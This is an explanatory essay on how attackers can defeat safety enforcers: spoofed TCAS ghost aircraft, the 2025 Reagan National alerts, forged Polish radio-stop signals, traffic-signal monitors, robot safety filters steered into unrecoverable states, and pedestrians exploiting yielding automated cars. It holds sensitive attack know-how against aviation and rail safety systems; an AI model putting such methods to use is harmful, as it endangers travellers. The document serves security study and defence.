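Coordination also requires both crews to follow their TCAS instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend and the other followed a controller's instruction to descend, even though its TCAS had told it to climb. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) notes that the aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instructions, unless doing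 so would endanger the aircraft. International rules expect them to respond within five seconds, which leaves little time to question a false advisory.

### Simulated attacks on ACAS X

TCAS's successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the hand-written rules with large tables that score each possible advisory. The ACAS X standard includes working code, which Smith and colleagues used to simulate attacks on 6,000 real flight paths near six airports.

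The simulated attacker stays on the ground and answers the target's interrogations as if it were an aircraft, reporting an altitude close to the target's. It replies after the normal delay, so this "ghost" aircraft appears as far away as the transmitter really is. For each flight path, a program ran up to 20 rounds of search for the most disruptive version of the attack.

The attack triggered a resolution advisory on 44% of the flight paths and moved the aircraft an average of 590 feet from its intended altitude. Aviation authorities normally treat a deviation of more than 300 feet as an incident. Aircraft waiting to land often circle in a stack with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, so one false advisory could bring real aircraft close enough to trigger further advisories. Controllers would then have to rearrange the traffic around an aircraft that they are not allowed to instruct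 until its crew reports that the conflict is over.

The attack's success depended heavily on altitude, because a ground transmitter that can't appear closer than it is needs its target to fly low and nearby. Smith and colleagues calculated that aircraft between 2,350 and 13,306 feet would be the most exposed, and the simulations supported this. The table shows the percentage of flight paths on which the attack triggered a resolution advisory.

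| Flight path | All altitudes | Entirely between 2,350 and 13,306 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Descending | 67.8 | 85.9 |
| Level | 20.1 | 60.3 |
| Climbing | 30.4 | 84.6 |
| All | 44.0 | 78.9 |

Descending aircraft appear more than twice as vulnerable as climbing ones in the first column, mostly because of altitude. More than half of the descending paths lay entirely within the exposed band, compared with a fifth of the climbing paths. Altitude also helps explain why the attack worked on 63% of paths at London Heathrow but only 19% at Washington Dulles, which had the fewest paths in the band.

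These percentages, like those for drone swarms, are for the best attack that a search found, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The simulated pilots also obeyed immediately, and no controller intervened. Smith and colleagues consider a mid-air collision unlikely, because the attacker can start a disturbance but can't control what follows.

Repeated false alerts could also lead crews to turn TCAS down or off, as one pilot expected would happen with Auto GCAS. In a flight-simulator study that Smith and colleagues cite, crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to switch it to traffic advisories only or to standby.

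### Attacks on certified equipment

For years, researchers suspected that TCAS was open to attack but could not carry out an attack on real equipment because they could not reply to it fast enough. Longo and colleagues were the first to succeed, demonstrating three attacks on a certified TCAS unit in a test system. They kept its antennas in a shielded enclosure so that no signals escaped.

The first two attacks created a ghost aircraft that triggered a traffic advisory or a resolution advisory. The team could also make the ghost take part in the negotiation and influence the direction of the TCAS instructions to the pilots. The third attack disabled resolution advisories. The TCAS standard lets ground stations lower an aircraft's sensitivity to prevent nuisance alerts, and TCAS does not check who sent the command. Every attempt in the tests worked immediately. The effect lasts 240 seconds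 unless the attacker renews it. ACAS X does not use this sensitivity setting, so it isn't vulnerable to the third attack.

Timing limits the first two attacks. To make the ghost appear closer than the transmitter, the attacker has to reply sooner than a real transponder would. The team's equipment could reliably reply 28 microseconds early, which shortens the apparent distance by $\frac{c}{2} \times 28\ \mu s \approx 4.2$ kilometres. A transmitter up to 4.2 kilometres away could therefore make a ghost appear next to the aircraft.

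The attacker also needs time, because a resolution advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear. An aircraft at cruising speed covers 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds, and from this Longo and colleagues estimated a success rate of around 80%. But airliners usually cruise at an altitude of about 10 kilometres, well out of range of an attacker on the ground. Near an airport the attacker would have longer, since an aircraft approaching at 80 metres per second takes more than 50 seconds to cover the same distance.

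Other conditions would be harder to meet outside the laboratory. No other devices shared the frequency during the tests, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's signals from many. The attacker would also need a powerful transmitter and an accurate estimate of the victim's position. The ghost always appears in the direction of the transmitter, but that hardly restricts the attack because TCAS only gives vertical instructions.

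### The Reagan National alerts

On 1 March 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received advisories about an aircraft that they could not see, despite good visibility, and that did not show up on the controllers' radar. A collision near the same airport had killed 67 people a month earlier. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and from the data that aircraft broadcast during a resolution advisory. Over three hours, eight aircraft received resolution advisories and two more received only traffic advisories. Three crews broke off their landings. Nearly all of the 110 broadcasts put the intruder at 2,300 feet, and half of the reported distances were 370 metres or less.

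The paper argues that a transmitter on the ground created a ghost aircraft. The affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and from model years between 2004 and 2021, so a shared fault is improbable. Pilots would probably have seen a real aircraft at that distance. A drone would have had to keep pace with one airliner after another at about 80 metres per second, while holding the same altitude. The distances rule out a stationary transmitter that replied with the normal delay. Circles drawn around each aircraft, with the reported distance as the radius, would all cross at such a transmitter, but they have no common point. A transmitter that replied early could explain this, because the reported distances would all be too short.

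Longo and colleagues built such a transmitter and tested it in a shielded enclosure, where it appeared 1.9 kilometres closer than it was. This makes their explanation feasible but doesn't prove it.

They also estimated where the signals came from. The most likely point was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, the restricted airspace around the Naval Observatory, where the US vice-president lives. The paper gives P-56B a likelihood of 94.1% relative to the best-fitting point, which is not the probability that the transmitter was in P-56B. The paper also reports that data from two aircraft narrowed the source to 4.3 square kilometres, but this is a 33% confidence region, so by the method's own estimate the source was more likely to be outside it.

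At a hearing on 27 March, US Senator Ted Cruz blamed the alerts on improper testing of counter-drone technology by the Secret Service and the Navy. According to DroneXL's *Counter drone tests trigger false collision warnings* (2025), he added that the Navy had apparently used the same frequency band as TCAS, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned both agencies against it. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) also attributed the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment in a letter of 14 April. The letter cited FAA information that the Secret Service had broken agreed operating limits and notification rules, according to Unmanned Airspace's *House Representatives sound alarm on Secret Service use of C-UAS*. FedScoop reports that the Department of Homeland Security opened an investigation.

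The agencies' own statements were less clear. The Navy told the journalist Jeff Wise that it was not involved, and the Secret Service at first denied testing any drone system. *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* (Wise, 2025) cites an unnamed government source who said the Secret Service had been testing equipment at the Naval Observatory. When Wise asked again, a Secret Service spokesman said the agency was reviewing the event to ensure that "our systems" did not interfere with air traffic. The FAA said it had found the source of the problem and corrected it.

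Neither account is complete. The evidence for an attack is about the signals and doesn't identify an attacker or a motive. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that "detection alone does not constitute attribution". They suggest that a hostile state could have placed a transmitter near P-56B to cast suspicion on the US government, but they have no evidence that one did.

The counter-drone account doesn't explain why the equipment would imitate an aircraft. Ryan Gerdes, a security researcher at Virginia Tech, told Wise that drones generally don't carry TCAS, so a counter-drone system would have no obvious reason to interfere with it. Ordinary interference could drown out transponder replies but would be unlikely to produce a ghost that stayed at 2,300 feet for three hours. Longo and colleagues suggest that the equipment may have been designed to create ghost aircraft that keep real ones out of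 restricted airspace. No agency has confirmed this, and neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had published an explanation when Longo's team wrote their paper.

The two accounts are compatible, since both involve a transmitter near the Naval Observatory. Given the statements from the FAA and the Secret Service, government equipment is the most likely source, but it's unclear whether the ghost was intended or a side effect. Either way, TCAS responded as it would have to a deliberate attack. According to Giacomo Longo, at least one crew ignored its resolution advisory. He told Wise that false alerts could teach pilots to disregard real ones.

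### The US government's advisory

The US cybersecurity agency CISA had published an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January 2025, less than six weeks before the alerts. It covers version 7.1, the global standard, and all earlier versions. It lists two vulnerabilities, matching the attacks Longo and colleagues had demonstrated: TCAS relies on untrusted inputs, and an outsider can change its settings. Operators can fix the second by switching to ACAS X or upgrading the transponder, according to OPSGROUP's *DC False Alerts*. For ghost aircraft, the advisory offers no mitigation and describes an attack outside a laboratory as unlikely.

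The advisory also describes the flaws as exploitable only from an "adjacent network", which here means that the attacker must be within radio range and can't attack over the internet. That restriction would not have excluded a transmitter near an approach path.

Longo and colleagues briefed CISA on their findings about Reagan National and wrote that the agency was updating the advisory. A copy of the record from April 2026 still showed no revision since CISA first published it.

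### Polish trains

The older analogue radio system on Polish railways has an even simpler trigger, an emergency function called "radio-stop". Staff who notice a danger, such as an obstacle on the line, can send a signal that makes every train in the area brake automatically. The signal was public knowledge and carried no proof of who had sent it.

On the night of 25 August 2023, unauthorised radio-stop signals halted about 20 trains in north-western Poland, the BBC reported. Whoever sent them also broadcast the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin. The railway operator said passengers had not been in danger, and services were running again within hours. Further incidents followed over the next few days, and police arrested two Polish men in Białystok.

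*Wired* reported in 2023 that equipment costing as little as $30 could send the signal. The attacker doesn't need to calculate a position or reply within microseconds. The attack also affects every train in range at once, so it can do far more harm relative to its cost than stopping one car. The trains' equipment worked correctly, and a stationary train is usually safe. But a driver can't tell a false signal from a genuine one, so someone has to confirm there is no emergency before the trains can leave.

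### Traffic signals that fail safe

In the 2014 study *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined a network of nearly 100 traffic signals with the permission of the road agency that ran it. The signals communicated by radio without encryption, and the equipment still used default passwords. Anyone who got into the network at one junction could reach the controllers at the others.

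Each junction also had an enforcer, called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. This separate hardware checks the lights against a list of permitted combinations. If the controller tries to show green to two crossing streams of traffic, the monitor overrides it and switches the junction to a safe state such as flashing red. Physical wiring on a circuit board sets the list, so an intruder on the network can't alter it.

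This design protects drivers because an attacker who compromises a controller still can't give green lights to crossing traffic. But the attacker can make the controller attempt a forbidden combination, which makes the monitor take over. Ghena and colleagues pointed out that a technician then has to reset the monitor at the junction, so an attacker could disable junctions faster than technicians could restore them. If each visit took half an hour, 100 junctions would need 50 hours of work, and the attacker could trigger the monitors again afterwards.

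| System | Who can trigger an override | Who is affected | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Anyone with suitable equipment a few kilometres from the aircraft | Aircraft in range, which climb, descend or abandon a landing | Pilots report that the conflict is over, and controllers direct the aircraft back |
| Polish radio-stop | Anyone with a cheap transmitter in radio range | Every train that receives the signal | Staff rule out an emergency and let the trains leave |
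| Traffic signals in the 2014 study | Anyone who gets into the network | Drivers at every junction the attacker chooses | A technician resets each monitor by hand |

### Why authentication is hard to add

The traffic signals were the easiest of the three to secure because one agency owned the whole network and the link to the controllers did not have to work within microseconds. The researchers recommended encrypting the radio links, changing the default passwords and blocking unnecessary connections, none of which required changing the monitor.

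TCAS is much harder to change because units on aircraft from every country have to work together. The specification requires each unit to accept any correctly addressed message. If a new unit rejected messages without a valid signature, it would ignore older aircraft, and the plane carrying it might collide with one. If it accepted them, an attacker could pose as an older aircraft, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. The ghost at Reagan National appeared to have an old transponder, so signing only modern messages would not have stopped it.

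The messages also leave little room for a signature. A modern transponder message has 56 or 112 bits, while a common type of digital signature has 512. Shorter authentication codes exist, but they require the sender and receiver to share a secret key. Aircraft that have never exchanged messages would need a way to obtain one, and if every aircraft used the same key, an attacker who extracted it from one could impersonate any other. Longer messages would also take up more time on frequencies that aircraft already share with radar stations.

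Even a valid signature would not confirm the distance, because TCAS measures distance from the timing of the reply, not its contents. Distance-bounding protocols address this by requiring the other side to answer an unpredictable question within a strict time limit. An attacker can't reply early without guessing the answer. But both sides would need new equipment, which regulators would have to certify.

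A safety system also has to work when authentication fails. An expired key or a damaged message could hide a real aircraft. Similarly, rejecting a genuine radio-stop signal could kill people, which is far worse than the delays caused by a false one. At the time of the 2023 incidents, Poland planned to move most of its railway radio to a digital system with authentication by 2025. Such a change takes years because trains and track need compatible equipment throughout.

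Checks on individual aircraft can begin sooner because other aircraft don't have to be upgraded first. In 2024, Longo and colleagues proposed measuring the vertical angle of each incoming signal. If a ghost's reported position is above the aircraft but its signal comes from the ground, the angle won't match the position. A second check uses the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency as the sender and receiver move closer together or further apart, to test whether the reported closing speed is genuine. Both checks provide the kind of independent measurement a monitor needs to recognise false readings. Smith and colleagues recommend showing such anomalies to the crew instead of discarding the data automatically, since an unusual signal might still come from a real aircraft.

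Authorities can also look for the attacker's transmitter, which has to broadcast at high power on frequencies reserved for aviation. However, Smith and colleagues estimate that sensors around a single airport would have to cover about 3,000 square kilometres. The method that Longo and colleagues applied to Reagan National doesn't need this sensor network, because it uses the data that aircraft already broadcast during a resolution advisory. In simulations of the type of attack they suspect, it located the transmitter with a median error of 855 metres. But it needs at least two affected aircraft, and it works automatically only if the ghost imitates an older transponder, because the broadcasts don't include the position of an intruder with a modern one. Longo and colleagues therefore propose adding the intruder's distance, bearing and altitude to the broadcasts for every kind of transponder,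 and sending the broadcasts during traffic advisories too.

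## Steering a system into states its enforcer cannot recover from

An enforcer with accurate sensors, authentic messages and intact code can still fail to prevent a collision if the machine leaves its recoverable set. An attacker who can steer the machine out of that set doesn't have to interfere with the enforcer.

### Safe but already lost

Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 4 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs $4^2/(2 \times 4) = 2$ metres to stop. If it is still moving at full speed 1.5 metres from the wall, it hasn't touched anything, so it is still in the safe set. But even if it brakes fully from there, it will hit the wall half a second later at 2 metres per second.

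A well-built enforcer never lets the robot reach an unrecoverable state, because it brakes at least 2 metres from the wall. The attack therefore depends on a mistake in the trigger set, but a small one is enough. Suppose the designers measured the braking of an empty robot, and a user gives it a load that reduces its deceleration to 3 metres per second squared. The robot now needs 2.67 metres to stop, so an enforcer that triggers at 2.2 metres will act too late, even though the distance readings are correct.

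### Two requirements that no command meets

An enforcer can also fail when it can meet each of its requirements separately but not all of them together. Suppose the vehicle ahead of A slows down, and A has to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more to avoid hitting it. The vehicle behind is following so closely that it will hit A if A brakes at more than 2. A's brakes can deliver 4, so A could meet either requirement alone, but no braking command meets both.

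Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call a set of requirements compatible if at least one command satisfies them all. To test this, they write each requirement as an expression that must not be negative, multiply the expressions by positive weights and add them up. If the command cancels out and leaves a negative number, the requirements conflict. If no choice of weights leads to such a contradiction, a suitable command exists. Here, the requirements on a braking command $b$ are $b - 3 \ge 0$ and $2 - b \ge 0$. With both weights set to 1, they add up to $-1 \ge 0$, which is false whatever A does.

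A hostile driver can create the conflict by slowing down in front of A or closing up behind it, and the other car involved may be ordinary traffic. Some filters include slack, which lets them miss a requirement in exchange for a penalty, so that they aren't left without an answer. If the penalty grows with the square of the miss and is the same for both requirements, the filter will choose 2.5 and break both. Designers can do better by deciding in advance which requirement the filter should relax.

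Cohen and colleagues also proved that conflicts can't arise in one large class of systems. If the controller can steer each limited quantity independently and every upper limit lies above its lower limit, a suitable command always exists. But the theorem assumes fixed limits and doesn't account for how strong the commands can be, so it doesn't cover A, whose neighbours move and whose brakes have a maximum force. Most of the theory covers even less because it deals with only one constraint.

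### The feasibility margin

Many safety filters for robots express their constraint through a safety index $\phi$, a number that rises with danger. The filter's optimisation problem then becomes

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot\phi(x,u) \le -E, \quad u \in U.$$

Here $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the agent's proposal, and $U$ is the set of commands the robot can carry out. The escape rate $E$ is the speed at which the index has to fall. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, derived a test of whether this problem has a solution. In slightly simplified notation, their feasibility margin is

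$$F = C - E - L.$$

The control authority $C$ is the fastest rate at which any available command can push the index down. The drift $L$ is the rate at which the index would rise without a command. If $F$ is negative, no command is strong enough. The formula doesn't include the agent's proposal, so a careful agent can get into this situation as easily as a reckless one. With several constraints, every margin must be at least zero, but that isn't sufficient, as the conflict between A's neighbours shows.

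For the robot and the wall, let the index be the distance the robot would cover in 1.5 seconds minus its distance from the wall, $\phi = 1.5v - d$. The filter engages when the index reaches zero and stays on until the robot has stopped. At 4 metres per second without braking, the index rises by 4 metres per second, so $L$ is 4. Full braking reduces that rate by $1.5 \times 4 = 6$, so $C$ is 6. The margin is therefore $2 - E$.

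Suppose the robot comes round a corner at 4 metres per second with a wall 3 metres ahead. It could stop a metre short of the wall, but the agent proposes to keep going, so the filter applies the least braking that meets the requirement.

| Escape rate | Margin at 4 m/s | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 metres | Robot hits the wall |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 metres | Robot stops in time |
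| 3 | −1 | – | No command meets the requirement |

In the first row, the filter meets its requirement at every step until the robot hits the wall. The index falls throughout because slowing down lowers it faster than approaching the wall raises it. The same escape rate would have been enough if the filter had engaged at 6 metres, as it would on a straight approach. In the last row, meeting the requirement would take braking at 4.67 metres per second squared, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The robot would still be saved if its software responded to this unsolvable problem by braking fully, but not if it passed on the agent's command.

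Only escape rates between about 1.6 and 2 work from 3 metres. No escape rate works from 2.5 metres, although full braking would still stop the robot in time. Bao and colleagues prove a more general version of the first failure. If the index when the filter engages is higher than the clearance the filter is supposed to maintain, any constant escape rate that is low enough ends in contact.

A filter that computes only the next command can't prevent either failure. With a low escape rate, it finds a valid command at every step, so it doesn't detect that the robot is running out of room. With a high escape rate, the problem becomes unsolvable only after the robot has entered the bad state, when it's too late to choose a different way in.

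### One user's request and another user's collision

Bao and colleagues tested whether someone without special access could bring a humanoid robot into such a state. Their attacker knows the safety filter and its settings, perhaps from studying an identical robot, as well as the positions of the obstacles and another user's task. During the attack, the attacker can only submit ordinary requests, such as moving a hand to a certain point. The sensors stay accurate and nobody alters the software.

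The attacker's request comes just before the victim's task and leaves the robot in a posture from which that task fails. Bao and colleagues count this as an attack only if the task succeeds without the request, the request succeeds by itself, and the task fails when it follows the request. The robot therefore fails while working for the victim, and an investigator who looked only at the last request before the collision would find nothing wrong with it.

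The team tested seven filters based on three methods. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) uses a constant escape rate, while control barrier functions (CBF) and the sublevel safe set method (SSS) use a rate that grows with the index. The other four are variants called R-SSA, R-CBF, R-SSS and p-SSA. In simulations with a single obstacle, the team found at least one working attack on each filter.

These simulations show that the attacks exist, but under conditions that favour the attacker. The team chose both the obstacle's position and the request, whereas a real attacker may be unable to choose where the obstacle is. It's also unclear how safe the original tasks were. The paper lists minimum distances from the obstacle of 0.0187 to 0.2729 centimetres. If that unit is right, the arm missed the obstacle by less than 3 millimetres even without an attack. If the unit should be metres, the gaps ranged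 from about 2 to 27 centimetres.

One attack on SSA shows both failures from the wall example. A robot has to move its right arm from below an obstacle in front of its chest to a point on the obstacle's left. It does this safely unless an earlier request has sent the arm to the right of the obstacle. In that case, the arm moves so fast on the way back that it hits the obstacle, even though SSA engages before the collision and steers it away. Raising the escape rate stopped the attack, but raising it further made the attack work again, because SSA could no longer find a command that met the requirement. The part of the arm closest to the obstacle had changed, for instance from the wrist to the elbow, and the robot had less control authority over the new part.

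The team then tried one randomly chosen attack per filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They used only attacks on the upper body with a stationary obstacle, partly because a collision could ruin the $50,000 robot. They report that all seven filters failed on the robot as they had in simulation, so the failures are unlikely to have come from errors in the simulator. But seven selected cases can't show how often an attack would succeed on real hardware.

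### How many requests cause a failure

A larger test in simulation compared random requests with a program called SIREN that searches for harmful ones. According to the abstract, SIREN found three times as many attacks as random requests did, but the results table lists 3,277 and 1,760, a ratio of 1.86. The text describes 35 scenarios, five for each of seven filters, while the table counts 40. Each method had 125 attempts per scenario, so the reported success rates of 65.5% and 35.2% fit only 40 scenarios.

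The success rate of random requests matters more than the ratio. About a third of random requests in these scenarios made the next task fail, so an ordinary user could cause a collision by accident. At least one random request also succeeded as an attack in every scenario, but the team had selected scenarios where they already knew an attack existed. They say they can't estimate how common such scenarios are, and that many scenarios have no successful attack.

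That admission conflicts with the paper's claim elsewhere that an adversary can "always" steer the robot into a state where such a filter has no solution. The abstract refers to filters "shipped with humanoid robots", but according to the paper's ethics statement, manufacturers don't yet include the tested filters in their default configurations. The team did not test a complete robot. Errors in the robot's estimates of its own position or the obstacle's could make an attack fail, or cause a collision the attacker had not planned.

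Starting the search near obstacles did not find more attacks, so a robot whose only defence is to reject requests for points close to an obstacle would still accept many harmful ones.

### Mitigations for a robot that can't simply stop

The most direct repair would be to find settings that suit each task and its surroundings, but nobody has a general method for this. Bao and colleagues also suggest filters that adjust their settings during operation. A more practical option is to stop users from inserting requests into a schedule the robot has already accepted. This makes the system less flexible, since urgent requests have to wait. It also works less well for a robot with a fixed routine, because an attacker can guess the next task and book the slot before it.

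Returning the robot to a standard posture after every request can fail in the same way, because the movement starts from a posture the attacker chose. Bao and colleagues warn that moving to a fixed recovery pose can make a humanoid fall or collide.

They also consider a monitor that halts the robot on contact, which limits the damage without preventing the collision. Most machines are easy to halt because cutting the power stops them, but a walking humanoid falls over if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is standing still and balancing, which requires working motors and a working controller.

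Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a safety system for a G1 robot that moves small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain guards the open side of the workspace. If anyone crosses it or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sends a wireless stop command, and the robot stops and remains standing until an operator resets the system.

Established standards cover this system up to the point where the stop command leaves the safety controller. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, the parts that detect a danger and decide to stop have a combined rate of about $5.9 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 170 million hours. Two switches then cut the power, and engineers can calculate a failure rate for them too. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the G1's response to the command, which depends on balancing software running on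 a computer without a safety rating. The command may also arrive while the robot has one foot in the air.

A humanoid in mid-step may be in a state from which it can't stop safely. Ding and colleagues cite a neural network that predicts whether a safe stop is still possible and intervenes before it becomes impossible. This comes close to what the filters lack, but the prediction is a probability and doesn't guarantee a safe stop.

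### Computing the winning region in advance

A shield avoids these failures by working backwards from the rule before the machine starts. It begins with the set of states that break the rule. It then adds every state where the opponent is to move and can move into the set, and every state where the controller is to move and all of its moves lead into the set. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. The states outside the set form the winning region.

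The robot at 4 metres per second and 1.5 metres from the wall is in the losing set, because every braking command leads to a collision. Vehicle A between its neighbours is also in the losing set if the model includes both of them. The shield therefore blocks the earlier actions that would lead to these states. Inside the winning region, the shield always has at least one action to permit, unlike a filter whose problem has no solution.

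This guarantee holds only if the system starts inside the winning region. Brorholt and colleagues note in their paper on compositional shielding that ensuring safety from outside it is "hopeless". If an attacker puts the system outside that region before the shield is switched on, or by a move that the model left out, the shield can't bring it back.

The calculation also depends on a correct model. Bettina Könighofer, who helped develop shielding, calls this shielding's "central assumption" in the abstract of a lecture for the ECOOP 2026 conference. In the loaded-robot example, a shield computed for an empty robot would fail in the same way as the enforcer that triggers at 2.2 metres.

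Designers also have to assume limits on what opponents can do. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) proves that tighter limits can only enlarge the winning region or leave it unchanged. But the larger region is valid only against opponents who stay within those limits. If a real vehicle can brake harder than the model allows, some states that the shield treats as winning are already lost.

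Finally, a shield can be computed only if the system has few enough states. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint. If each variable can take only ten values, the arm has $10^{14}$ states, without counting the rest of the body or the obstacles. Humanoids therefore use filters that compute one step at a time, even though a shield would give a stronger guarantee.

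Auto GCAS and the Black-Box Simplex architecture check a recovery path before each step, which takes less computation than finding the whole winning region. This approach requires a reliable fallback, which a humanoid doesn't yet have. Bao and colleagues regard predictive control that always keeps a safe command available as an open research problem.

### Testing a network before anyone attacks it

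The calculation can be useful for small systems even if nobody installs the shield. Hsain and Almuhammadi propose solving the safety game at design time to check whether a system has any safe defence. Because one side must be able to win such a game, a negative answer proves that no defence exists within the model.

The example is a network of five hosts: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts with control of the gateway. It can spread to connected hosts, and it can try at most twice to destroy a host it controls. The defender can inspect, isolate, restore and repair hosts. The rule is that the attacker must never control, or have destroyed, both the database and the backup at the same time, and that at least three hosts must keep running.

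The game has 150,000 states, of which 100,000 already violate the rule. Of the other 50,000, only 23,730 are winning for the defender. In the remaining 26,270, the rule still holds but the attacker can force a violation, as with the robot 1.5 metres from the wall. The attacker needs just one move from 19,238 of these states, and three or four from 640. The totals include states that could never occur in play, so they don't show how likely a defender is to reach a losing state.

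The starting state was winning in the original network and in four modified versions. Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, restricting both to the winning region, and measured the average share of hosts that stayed clean.

| Version of the network | Winning states | Hosts kept clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,730 | 53.9 |
| Many more links between hosts | 23,310 | 22.7 |
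| Unlimited destruction | 20,526 | 47.5 |
| Only two hosts must stay in operation | 33,966 | 77.9 |
| One forgotten link removed | 23,858 | 80.7 |

The networks with the lowest and highest shares of clean hosts differ by only 548 winning states. Both have a safe defence, but in the network with the lowest share, the attacker holds or has disabled most of the hosts, or the defender has disconnected them. This happens because extra links let the attacker spread faster without taking away the defender's safe responses. As with a stalled vehicle, a proof of safety doesn't show how much of the system will keep working. The shares of clean hosts are less certain than the proof because they come from ten training runs per network, and a better attacker might do more harm.

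The method produces one result for the whole network from one starting state, so it doesn't directly identify which parts a defender can hold. To find out, designers have to change a part and solve the game again. One such test removed the forgotten link, a VPN connection that let the attacker reach the workstation without going through the web server. This added only 128 winning states for the defender, all states from which the attacker had needed three or four moves to force a violation, but it raised the share of clean hosts by 27 percentage points.

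So far, the yes-or-no verdict has been the same for every network tested: all five versions had a safe defence, and so did 90 randomly generated networks under the same rules. The model also assumes that both sides take turns, that every action has a predictable result and that the defender sees the state of every host. This last assumption is hard to reconcile with the model's definition of a "compromised" host as one that the attacker controls without the defender's knowledge. The shield's permitted actions depend on which hosts are compromised, so a real defender would need to know this, which the definition rules out.

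Size is the other limit, because each additional host multiplies the number of states by five. Ten hosts would produce about 470 million states, and twenty about $4.6 \times 10^{15}$.

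## Learning to exploit predictable overrides

A reliable enforcer reacts the same way every time, so other agents can learn what it will do and plan around it. Overrides also affect what the supervised agent learns. If the enforcer blocks all of the agent's dangerous actions, the agent may never learn to avoid proposing them.

### When it pays to step out

Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross in front of an approaching car. Crossing now gains 1 unit compared with waiting, and being hit costs 1,000. If $p$ is the chance that the car fails to yield, the expected gain from crossing is

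$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 1000 = 1 - 1001p.$$

The pedestrian gains on average by crossing if $p$ is below 1 in 1,001. If one human driver in 200 would fail to stop, the pedestrian can expect to lose about 4 units and should wait. If an enforcer cuts the failure rate to one in 100,000, the pedestrian can expect to gain 0.99 units and should cross every time.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this kind of reasoning to the future of urban traffic. It compares an encounter between a pedestrian and a car to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball's summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains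 that an automated car removes the doubt about whether it will stop. As long as the car has room to brake, pedestrians can cross in front of it with impunity. For the same reason, cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane and other automated cars can cut in.

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three outcomes that Millard-Ball considers possible. Pedestrians may take over city centres, with cars dropping people off at the edge. Cities may respond with fences and fines, and hold pedestrians liable for collisions. Or people may keep driving themselves because automated cars are too slow in town. Millard-Ball doesn't see the first outcome as a failure, because planners could use it to create better streets for walking.

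Most of these pedestrians would only want to cross the road. But anyone who wants to obstruct a car, as some people have done with robotaxis, can use the same knowledge.

### Whether people behave this way

Pedestrians can't learn from their own experience that $p$ is below 0.001. To be 95% confident of it, they would need to cross about 3,000 times without being hit. They have to rely on what they hear about automated cars and what they see other people do.

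Experiments with drivers suggest that such information matters. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle and followed it more closely. The experimenters concluded that the drivers were exploiting its defensive behaviour. The paper cites two other studies, one based on Waymo's traffic recordings, which also found that people follow automated vehicles more closely. Their finding is weaker evidence of exploitation, because drivers may find a smooth automated car easier to follow.

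*In the driver's mind* (2024) found that drivers deciding whether to overtake behaved no differently when the oncoming vehicle was automated. The paper suggests that results conflict across studies because only some experimenters told drivers how the automated vehicle behaved. Drivers accepted shorter gaps at junctions in two studies that gave them this information, while three studies that didn't give it found no significant difference. The drivers in the overtaking experiment knew which vehicles were automated, but nobody had told them how those vehicles would react. If this hypothesis is correct, exploitation should become more common as people grow familiar with robotaxis.

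In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested pedestrians against a real vehicle that did not always give way. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings in front of the small one-person vehicle. Whenever the two were on course to collide, the vehicle chose between full speed and half speed every half second, at random but with weighted odds. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters. This figure is a poor guide to who would win in the street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. Soni and Fox didn't compare the results with those for a vehicle that always yields, so the trial can't show that the random choice made people more cautious.

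The three emergency stops in the trial are more informative. A safety operator, in effect an enforcer, rode as a passenger and held down a switch while the vehicle was moving. Letting go stopped the vehicle at once. In all three cases, the pedestrians said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one.

Overall, the volunteers behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, review earlier virtual reality experiments in which a simulated car could actually hit the participants, and people cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time. Soni and Fox think trust in the operator may explain their low figure. They also mention the vehicle's top speed of 0.2 metres per second and the possibility that they had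 measured discomfort at a near miss instead of fear of a collision.

### What might hold people back

The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians will be more careful as long as they can't tell which cars are automated. If automated cars always yield and one human driver in 100 doesn't, crossing in front of an unknown car is worth the risk only when at least about 90% of cars are automated.

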